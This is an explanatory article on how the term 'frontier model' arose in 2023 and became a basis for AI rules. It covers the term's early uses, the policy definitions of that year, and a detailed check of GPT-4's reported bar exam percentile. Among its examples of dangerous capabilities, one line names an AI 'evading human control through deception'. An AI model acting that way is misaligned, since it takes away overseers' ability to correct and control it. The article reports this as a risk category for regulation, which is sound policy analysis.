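# The frontier model: how the term arose in 2023 and became a basis for AI rules

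## What is a frontier model, and where did the term come from?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) says the phrase names "a position rather than a technology", so a model can drop out of the category without changing if another developer builds a better one. In 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. By March 2025, the examples in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, but not GPT-4.

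People disagree about the term beyond that rough sense, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that "frontier AI" still has no agreed definition. This matters because governments and companies have attached duties to the term since 2023 (testing, reporting, security), and someone has to decide which models those duties cover.

### The basic vocabulary

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Most of the training is self-supervised, which means that nobody has to label the data by hand. The developer has the model predict the next word of a text, slightly adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, after each error, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Adapting the trained model costs far less than training it from scratch. A company could make a tool for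 lawyers by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts, such as contracts. The researchers' examples of foundation models were BERT (a language model from Google), the image generator DALL-E, and GPT-3.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI", which means nearly the same thing as "frontier AI". According to Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, "general-purpose" emphasizes how many things a model can do, while "frontier" emphasizes how it compares with other existing models.

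Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) Several later rules use a figure of 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months.

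A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another or with humans. Which model counts as "the most capable" depends on the choice of benchmarks, since a model can lead in mathematics and trail in translation. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, some of the benchmarks it used were exams written for people, the best known being the bar exam.

A model is different from a system. The model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers. The system is what people use, which combines the model with features such as a chat window, content filters and search tools. The UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit applied "frontier AI" to the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* likewise separates safety work on the model from safety work on the product around it. Some later writers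 define the category more broadly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes agents (programs in which a model takes actions through other software) and robots built on frontier models, and its boundary depends on a system's tools and permissions. On that view, two systems with the same model can pose quite different risks.

### Uses before July 2023

An early use of the term appears in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. To show how costs had grown, the paper compares GPT-3 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network about ten years older. A graduate student trained AlexNet for a few thousand dollars on one desktop machine with two graphics processors, while GPT-3 cost an estimated several million. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that AlexNet was not a generative model, but says it was in its day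 "a frontier model in terms of computational consumption". "Frontier" here refers to the largest amount of computing anyone uses. AlexNet could only classify pictures, so it would not meet any later definition that requires general-purpose ability.

The same paper refers to "frontier generative models like GPT-3", again when discussing cost. Training one cost $1 million to $10 million, while building the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion. Anthropic's researchers concluded that publicly funded science could afford models well beyond the frontier of the time.

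A year later, Anthropic used the word differently. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which the company posted on 8 March, has a section on why safety research needs "frontier" systems, with the word still in quotation marks. Anthropic reasoned that large models differ in kind from small ones, that the most serious problems might appear only near human level, and that some safety methods do not work on small models at all. It used "frontier" to mean both large and capable, and did not distinguish between the two. The company also explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and begun to deploy it now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller, so the decision to deploy already depended on how the model compared with others.

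The same month, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) used the phrase "frontier training runs". (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit, then at Harvard, asked how governments could check that nobody was secretly training a prohibited model, and proposed monitoring the specialised chips that large runs need. Shavit wrote that frontier runs produce models with new capabilities "to which society most needs time to adapt", and suggested that these runs might also be the most likely to need enough hardware for an inspector to notice, an idea that compute thresholds later relied on.

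In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave what it described as a loose definition of a frontier model. The paper came mainly from Google DeepMind, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and several institutes. It defined a frontier model as one that is close to or better than the best existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues included both conditions because a more capable model offers more ways to cause harm, and researchers understand a novel one less well. In a footnote, they acknowledge that working out the "average capabilities" of the best models would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

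OpenAI's vocabulary only partly overlapped with this. In a 2023 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was consulting on AI accountability, OpenAI wrote of "highly capable foundation models". The definition of frontier AI in the best-known document of that summer begins with the same four words.

That document was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper of 6 July with 24 authors, several of them at OpenAI. It gave the term "frontier model" a new meaning by tying it to danger, but the term was already in use, and a footnote in the paper's appendix quotes the definition from Shevlane and colleagues. Even so, the abstract announces a focus on "what we term 'frontier AI' models", which reads like a coinage, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) credits Anderljung and colleagues with introducing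 "frontier model".

Probably no single person invented the term. "Frontier" was ordinary English for the leading edge of research, and a fairly small group made it a technical term over a few months. Seven people co-wrote both the May paper and the July one, and Shavit also co-wrote the July one. The group also had ready ways to reach policymakers. Two of the white paper's authors were affiliated with CNAS, a Washington think tank. By 20 July, CNAS (2023) was urging Congress to create a regulatory body specifically for frontier AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), another institute behind the white paper, also used the term in a submission to the US government, *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*.

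### Why the older names did not serve

The term "foundation model" was meant to be broad, but it covered too much. A rule written for foundation models would have applied to BERT as well as GPT-4. People had also begun to use the term loosely. According to *Data-Centric AI Governance*, they could by then apply it to any model whose training set they considered large.

Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's draft AI Act, which used it, and with other legislation. They also wanted a term for a narrower class of systems, those with general abilities that were also relatively advanced and novel. "Large language model" would have been too narrow, and they thought it was already going out of date because several of the leading models could handle images as well as text.

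The remaining candidate was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. In early 2023, people were already calling the leading companies "AGI labs", and in a survey that the white paper cites, 51 experts gave their views on what "AGI labs" should do. But as Schuett points out, some scholars think the best current models already count as AGI, while others doubt that anyone will ever build it. This disagreement makes it awkward to write a law about AGI. People who disagreed about AGI could still use "frontier" to talk about the same few companies.

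A drawback of the word "frontier" is that it is relative, so its meaning isn't fixed. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier AI a "dynamic category" and conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

### March to December 2023

The term went from research papers to government policy in about nine months:

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 6 July: Anderljung and colleagues published the white paper.
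- 21 July: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 26 July: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards; Anthropic (2023) published the founding statement.
- 19 September: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the company safety policies, having said in March that it planned public commitments of this kind.
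- 30 October: President Biden signed an executive order on AI, under which the NTIA then had to consult on "dual-use foundation models", the order's own term for a similar class.
- 1–2 November: The UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with frontier AI as its main subject.
- 18 December: OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

### One word for three things

By the end of that year people were using "frontier" for high performance, possible danger and large training runs, often without saying which they meant. GPT-4 was the obvious frontier model of 2023 on performance. It also qualified on size. Rijo reports that it was the earliest model in the research group Epoch AI's count of publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Whether it qualified as dangerous is less clear. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July that the foundation models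 then in use did not yet appear to have the capabilities they were worried about, though they thought regulators should assume that the next generation could have them. GPT-4 was therefore arguably not a frontier model by the white paper's definition.

Size and performance can separate too. The California report's examples for 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. (Parameters are not the same as training compute, but developers usually scale up both.)

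A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, but can test performance only once there is a model, and danger remains partly a matter of judgement even then. If size, performance and danger all pick out much the same models, a rule based on FLOP can still reach the dangerous ones. Otherwise, it will burden some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. How closely the three coincide can change from one year to the next.

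## What did GPT-4's bar exam result show?

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It also claimed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic benchmarks. GPT-4 does seem to have passed with some room to spare, but the top 10% figure is much harder to defend. A better estimate is the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time, and GPT-4 was probably a little below average on the written half.

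### The exams OpenAI chose

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on more than thirty exams and exercises written for people, from high-school exams to a sommelier theory test. It used recent past papers or practice exams from books it had bought, and hired contractors to grade the formal essays. For the bar exam, it relied on outside collaborators.

The results were uneven. The table gives some of OpenAI's scores, with its estimate of the human percentile in brackets. GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT. The AP (Advanced Placement) exams are for American high-school students.

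| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP English Language | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) |
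| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, noted that GPT-4's jump of 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam was far larger than its gain on any other test in the set. The paper also pointed out that GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the three writing tests, which is odd because half the marks on the bar exam are for writing.

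OpenAI qualified its claim of human-level performance. It began that sentence of the abstract by conceding that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

### How the researchers ran the bar exam

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), by Michael Bommarito and Daniel Katz, tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. The model trailed human test-takers by about 17%, and they thought a model might pass within 18 months. GPT-4 passed about three months later. Bommarito and Katz posted that result with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo in March 2023, and the journal version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), followed a year later.

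The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) takes twelve hours over two days and has three parts:

- The Multistate Bar Exam has 200 multiple-choice questions, with just under two minutes for each, and is worth 200 of the 400 points.
- The Multistate Essay Exam has six essay questions of 30 minutes each, worth 120 points.
- The Multistate Performance Test has two tasks of 90 minutes each, worth 80 points. Candidates get a file of documents and a small library of legal materials, and have to produce something a lawyer might write, such as a memo.

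On the multiple-choice part, the researchers told GPT-4 to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best answers. They gave it no worked examples, and in some runs they also asked for a justification. Averaged over all runs, its first choice was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 68% for the average human test-taker and 49% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 beat the human average in five of the seven subjects, all but constitutional law and torts.

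The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Each describes a situation and asks three or four questions about it. The researchers found that GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers when it saw one part at a time, so they entered the parts separately and lightly reworded those from the essay questions into complete sentences. Human candidates get the whole question at once, though they can split it up themselves.

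A law professor and a practising attorney who had co-written the paper then graded the answers. They discussed each one, compared it with the "good" answers that state bars publish, and agreed on a mark. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts, and most states treat 4 as a pass. It did worst on civil procedure, at 3.5. Its mistakes included miscalculating who gets what from an invalid trust and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that law students also find very hard.

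The parts add up to 297 points (157 + 84 + 56). OpenAI's figure of 298 includes one more point for multiple choice. States that use the exam set their pass marks between 260 and 273, with Arizona's the highest.

Gao and Arredondo worked at Casetext, which sold a legal AI assistant called CoCounsel. Casetext confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT takes the bar exam again* (2023). The study came out as part of the GPT-4 launch event, as Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* describes, so both Casetext and OpenAI stood to gain from a good result. That is a reason for someone else to check the result, especially the half that the authors graded themselves, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

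### Was the score right?

Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by repeating it with the official questions and the same prompts. He ran the test 50 times, compared with the original team's 18. GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original figure. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, made no significant difference.

The prompt mattered more. GPT-4 got 70.9% with only an instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% when Martínez included several sample questions with explained answers. On the exam's scale, those results are about 150 and about 164 points. If the written half stays at 140, the total ranges from 290 to 304, which is a pass everywhere, but the score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

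The written half is harder to verify. Official graders receive training, work from a detailed point sheet for each question, and grade 30 practice essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues had no such point sheet or training, and they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Martínez also objects to their use of published "good" answers from Maryland, whose examiners describe them as neither average nor necessarily perfect. It is unclear what marks those answers received, so comparing GPT-4's answers with them can't settle what mark GPT-4 should get.

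The team also seems to have converted marks into points by simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6, 84 out of 120 and 56 out of 80 are all 70%. Martínez explains, however, that examiners in the real exam rescale the written marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. A 4.2 from official graders might therefore have been worth either more or less than 140 points.

In the journal version, which lists Martínez's paper in its references, Katz and colleagues concede that they could not replicate official grading. They say that they tried to mark conservatively, that peers who saw samples gave the same or higher marks, and that any error is unlikely to be large enough to change their conclusions.

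GPT-4 probably did pass the bar exam. It scored 157 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed 113 from the written half to reach 270, a common pass mark, and 116 to pass in Arizona. Its written answers received an average mark of 4.2, and by the testing team's conversion, about 3.4 or 3.5 would have been enough. The written half still mattered. The same graders gave ChatGPT's written answers 97 points, and with that written score, GPT-4 would have had a total of 254 and failed in every state.

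So the pass depends on GPT-4's answers having been better than ChatGPT's, and the published examples make this believable. One question was about the rule on expert testimony, which has four requirements. GPT-4 identified all four, while ChatGPT missed one and began discussing a different rule.

### Was the percentile right?

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the UBE, does not publish percentiles for it. OpenAI listed its sources for the percentiles on other exams, but Martínez found that none of them covered the bar exam. The only explanation he found was a footnote in the March 2023 version of the bar exam study. It cites "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" and describes GPT-4's score as "approaching the 90th percentile".

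The chart that fits is from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which then had its own bar exam, similar to the UBE, and published percentiles for it. The chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. The footnote doesn't name the chart, so this is an inference, but it would explain the number.

February is a poor month for comparison because most people who take the exam then failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken the exam before. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

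July has repeaters too, about 23% of candidates nationally. Martínez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates only:

1. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The written half has about the same average because of the rescaling, so the average total is 287.6.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is not public. Martínez worked it out from New York's pass mark and its first-time pass rate, using σ = (x − μ) / z. Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations from the average at which the observed share of candidates would fail. His results imply a σ of about 35 points.
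3. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, and 10.4 / 35 is about 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 62% of first-time candidates score lower.

To compare GPT-4 with people who went on to qualify, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of first-time candidates. GPT-4 beats 62% of the full group, so it beats 31 of the remaining 69, or about 45%. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this comparison and his results section gives the 45th, and the journal version still contains both. His table puts the 48th percentile at a score of 300, so the 45th is the better figure for GPT-4's score of 298.

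| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

The last two rows assume a normal distribution and rely on one state's pass rate. The figures for the two halves in the last row also assume that everyone who passed overall passed each half. Better data could move the figures by a few points but could hardly support the original claim. For 298 to be at the 90th percentile of first-time candidates, the standard deviation would have to be about 8 points instead of 35.

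The figures for the written half are the least certain because they also depend on the disputed grading. Martínez calculates that a written score 9 points lower, only about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates instead of the 42nd.

Martínez also lowers the estimate for GPT-3.5, from about the 10th percentile to about the 2nd. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was therefore still very large, and he calls it impressive.

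### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

If GPT-4's training text included the exam questions, a high score could partly reflect memory. Researchers call this contamination.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-4's training data contained the exam questions by searching it for three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols. It reported 0% contamination for the bar exam. OpenAI acknowledged that this method misses questions with slightly different wording, and that it had not searched the smaller dataset used in the last stage of training. OpenAI's entry for the bar exam lists 400 questions, but the exam has 208 questions and 400 points, so it is unclear how many questions the search covered.

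Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the search, because the company did not disclose its training data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, argues that this makes the bar exam result hard to evaluate. It quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who thought contamination might have made the result too optimistic but said it was "hard to know for sure".

Some indirect evidence suggests that memorization was not the main factor. The written questions date from July 2022, and most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. OpenAI found 39% of the LSAT questions in the training data, and GPT-4 got 64% of those right, compared with 84% of the rest. But on ten recent Codeforces programming contests, GPT-4 did not solve a single problem in about half of OpenAI's simulations. That could mean GPT-4 struggled with anything new, or just that the contests were hard.

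The problem remained two years later, when *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) studied how well models learn to answer the bar exam's multiple-choice questions through extra training. The researchers could not be sure what the models had already read, so they tested each one before the extra training for signs that it knew the questions.

Even without any leaked questions, GPT-4 had an advantage over human candidates. Martínez says it effectively takes the exam "open-book", because it was trained on a large amount of legal text, while people take the exam without books. This is a fair point about comparisons with people, though candidates also spend months memorising rules, and lawyers can look things up at work.

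The performance test is useful because it gives test-takers the law they need and warns them not to rely on what they remember. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on it than on the essays, and were surprised when it did equally well. If their grading is roughly right, GPT-4 was doing more than reciting memorized material.

### Does the exam measure legal work?

States use the bar exam as one of several checks on prospective lawyers. The typical candidate has also completed seven years of higher education, and someone who can write a competent essay on contract law usually has many related abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. The exam is a useful test of people partly because these abilities tend to go together. They may not in a language model, so the same score is weaker evidence of what the model can do.

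Martínez adds reasons specific to this exam. It covers general legal principles, not the law of any one state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it would on the LSAT, where a better score can get someone into a better law school. GPT-4 was weaker on the written half, which is closer to real legal work. Martínez also cites a study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored below average on law school exams.

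*Caveat Lector* describes the bar exam as a test of people's actual ability to solve legal problems. It calls GPT-4's performance "unquestionably impressive" because some of the tasks required drafting memos about complicated situations. Katz and colleagues were also enthusiastic about legal uses, but they warned that GPT-4 could still invent sources or misread facts, and recommended keeping a human involved "for the foreseeable future".

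A later measurement shows that a model's exam scores can differ widely from its performance on practical work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that GPT-4 completed about half of software tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes. On the bar exam, the same model got passing marks on tasks that allow a person 90 minutes, or roughly 25 minutes for each part.

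The two figures are not directly comparable, because law and software are different fields and the tests are scored differently. GPT-4 often got partial credit on the bar exam for spotting some of the relevant issues, whereas a program that does only part of its job may be useless. The same is true of much professional work, such as drafting a contract, where one missing clause can make the contract worse than having none.

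### Why a pass stopped being informative

An exam can only distinguish between models near its level of difficulty. Some exams in OpenAI's March 2023 report were already too easy to distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Both models got the top mark in AP Art History, AP Environmental Science and AP Psychology, though their LSAT scores were far apart.

GPT-4 also scored high on several benchmarks designed for AI. It scored 96.3% on a set of grade-school science questions and 95.3% on a test of everyday common sense. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, it scored 86.4%, up from 70% for GPT-3.5. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, and the small gaps between their scores may then come from luck or faulty questions.

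The multiple-choice half of the bar exam went from very hard to fairly easy for language models within a few years. Katz and colleagues found that GPT-3, first released in 2020, got 34% right, when guessing would get 25%. The models of late 2022 got just under 50%, and GPT-4 got 76%. Passing the bar exam was big news in 2023 because no earlier model had done it, but in 2026 a pass doesn't show which models are the most capable, since a model from 2023 could already pass.

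### Publicity and definitions

The bar exam result made GPT-4's abilities easy to understand, because most people have some idea of how hard it is to become a lawyer, while few know what a score of 86.4% on MMLU means. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeated the researchers' description of the result as "a watershed moment".

People also stated the percentile more firmly as they repeated it. The footnote described GPT-4 as "approaching" the 90th percentile, and the ABA Journal kept that caution in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The journalist Karen Sloan, citing the researchers, reported that the score was in the 90th percentile. The Daily Journal, in *GPT-4 AI model passes Uniform Bar Exam, researchers say* (2023), was one of the few to stress that GPT-4 had "barely passed" the essays.

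It is harder to tell whether the results influenced officials. Governments took up the term "frontier" within months of GPT-4's launch, but ChatGPT had also reportedly gained more than 100 million users in its first 100 days, which alone would have got their attention. The timing doesn't show which mattered more.

The exam results did not define the term "frontier model". Katz called GPT-4 "a new frontier in AI's role in the legal profession" in Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), but he was using "frontier" in its ordinary sense. Neither Shevlane and colleagues' definition nor Anderljung and colleagues' includes an exam score. A model could pass the bar exam and be no help to someone building a weapon, so companies went on to develop separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

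## How did the documents of 2023 define the frontier?

GPT-4, the model people most often gave as an example of a frontier model, meets three of the six main 2023 definitions below. It fails two others if they are read literally, and it probably fails the sixth, which depends on how dangerous a model is. Most of the six compare a model with the best existing models, and none mentions exams.

### The wording

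In order of date, the definitions were:

- May: Shevlane and colleagues required a model to be "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". It also had to differ from other models in its scale, its design or its "mix of capabilities and behaviours".
- 6 July: Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities", and the capabilities had to be "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety".
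- 21 July: The White House's voluntary commitments covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The full text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.
- 26 July: Anthropic and the other three founders of the Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as "large-scale machine-learning models" that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".
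- 25 September: The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, set out the official definition. The government repeated it on 25 October in its discussion paper, *Frontier AI*: "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that are able to do many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".
- 1–2 November: At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It has nearly the same definition but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". (Narrow AI does one task or a few related ones.)

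The UK's definition shares most of its phrases with the Forum's, with one important change: it includes models that "match" the most advanced ones, while the Forum's includes only models that exceed them. A new model exactly as good as GPT-4 would therefore be a frontier model for the UK but not for the Forum. Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a law firm's commentary, traces much of the summit's focus to Anderljung and colleagues. That may be right about the summit's subject, but the UK's official definition doesn't mention danger.

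Read literally, the Forum's definition excludes every released model, because a released model is one of the existing models that a frontier model must exceed. Yet the Forum only admitted organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. The founders presumably meant models that were better than all others when they were released. GPT-4 would qualify on that reading, but Claude 2 came out four months later, so Anthropic, a founding member, would have had to show that Claude 2 was better than GPT-4.

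The White House had a clearer reason to look ahead, since the companies were making promises about their next models. They promised to have staff and outsiders try to make each major new model misbehave (red-teaming), to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. CNAS (2023) pointed out on 24 July that the promises did not cover any model no better than GPT-4. A company a year behind could therefore keep improving its models without the promises applying to any of them.

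A later version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) from September, instead covers models more powerful than the "current most advanced model" of the company making the commitment, so a company's next big model is in scope even if a competitor already has a better one.

### What Anderljung and colleagues meant

The white paper has four slightly different versions of its definition. The version above comes from the abstract. The one in the introduction mentions a threat to "global security" as well as public safety, and the one in the main discussion ends with just "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The version in the appendix is stricter and covers a model only if there is "good reason to believe" it could have such capabilities. That requires some evidence, whereas people could say of almost any large new model that it could be dangerous.

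"Frontier AI Regulation" gives no score or size for "highly capable", the vaguest part of its definition. It suggests starting with foundation models that advance the state of the art, and using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify them. It adds that this approach should change with experience, since better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

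The paper uses "foundation model" in its usual sense, which requires that the model be trained on broad data. That is clear enough for research, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as "broad". The paper suggests that training data is broad if it includes data on many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would cover a huge collection of web pages but not a set of weather records. It also considers having the regulator list types of model, or abilities such as answering questions competently on many subjects, but finds none of these options fully satisfactory.

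The definition says "could possess" because many of the safety practices in the paper, such as assessing risks before training starts, apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. If the definition covered only models that had already shown dangerous capabilities, a developer would not learn that the rules applied until after the period they were meant to cover. According to the paper, there was no known rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous. Whether a model is dangerous can also change after it is finished. Users found, for example, that a language model often solves problems better if they ask it to reason step by step, and a company can add new abilities by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools.

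As for "severe risks to public safety", the authors had in mind serious physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through deliberate misuse or by accident. They gave four examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction from the user
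- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic strength
- evading human control through deception

They did not say exactly where the line should be. Shevlane and colleagues had been more specific about "extreme" risks, suggesting tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as possible measures. But they used these figures to describe the risks that evaluations should look for, and a model could be part of their frontier without posing such a risk.

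### Why the definition was too imprecise for a law

Anderljung and colleagues write that lawyers generally want a definition to cover the cases that need regulating and no others, to be understandable to non-experts, and to make it easy to tell whether a given case is covered. For AI, they add that a developer should know whether a planned model is covered before building it. Their own definition does not meet this requirement because it depends on capabilities that no one can reliably predict.

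"Frontier AI Regulation" considers two ways to make "sufficiently dangerous" more precise. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities, but might gradually extend it until it burdened developers unnecessarily. Alternatively, legislators could set out factors for the regulator to weigh, such as the size and probability of the additional harm a model would cause. The paper mentions the scale in the UK's National Risk Register as a possible template, but predicts that such estimates would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

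Another option was to compare models with one already tested, instead of measuring each model's danger directly. If thorough testing shows that model A is not dangerous, any less capable general-purpose model should be safe too, and the law need only cover models that are more capable. As developers test stronger models and find them safe, the law would cover fewer and fewer models.

It is hard to know in advance which models are better. Model B may use less compute and data than model A but have a more efficient algorithm, and that difference alone might make B risky. On this point, the white paper quotes the definition from Shevlane and colleagues in footnote 84, because it includes being different from other models as part of being at the frontier.

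The authors were still optimistic that a good legal definition was possible. They expected any definition to cover some harmless models, so they wanted clear exemptions, such as one for models trained with less than a set amount of compute. Some of them would have preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator could identify without first deciding whether the resulting model was dangerous.

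### Narrow models

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does little else, so it is not a frontier model by Anderljung and colleagues' definition, and would not be one even if it were dangerous.

"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that narrow models could also be dangerous. It describes an experiment in which researchers directed a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. The system identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

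The definition excludes models built for a narrow and dangerous purpose, such as finding poisons, because their developers intend the harm or can at least foresee it. Existing laws should already apply to these developers, and courts can more easily hold them liable because they knew what the model was for. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that it has acquired a dangerous ability. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune for a narrow and dangerous purpose still counts as frontier AI.

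This reasoning works better for tools built for weapons work than for scientific tools. The drug-discovery system was an ordinary research tool before the researchers changed its goal, so a court could find no harmful intent in its original developers. The paper does say that changing existing laws is "appropriate and urgent" if they do not clearly cover dangerous narrow models.

The UK government changed its position on whether frontier AI included narrow AI. Its discussion paper excluded "powerful narrow AI" from frontier AI, citing AlphaFold, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL-E 3 as examples. A diagram in the paper put dangerous narrow AI, such as models for bioengineering, on the summit's agenda as a separate category alongside frontier AI, but left out foundation models that were behind the frontier. A week later, the Bletchley Declaration included dangerous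 narrow AI in its definition of the frontier.

The Declaration's grammar makes this hard to apply. The words "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" come after both the general-purpose models and the narrow ones. If they apply to both, it is unclear whether a protein model would have to match the best protein model or GPT-4, which does completely different things. The UK government, which chaired the summit, described what the countries had reached as "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI", so perhaps nobody expected the sentence to be precise.

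The documents treated image generators differently. The White House commitments required a model to be generative, not general-purpose, although Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* described them as covering general-purpose models. The commitments included DALL-E 2 in the current frontier, so an image generator better than DALL-E 2 would have been in scope. The UK classed DALL-E 3 as narrow AI, not frontier AI.

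### Cutting edge or dangerous?

After a series of workshops in the summer of 2023, Toner and Fist explained that "frontier AI" can refer to two categories. Toner worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Fist worked at CNAS. The workshop participants included supporters and sceptics of regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI gave technical advice.

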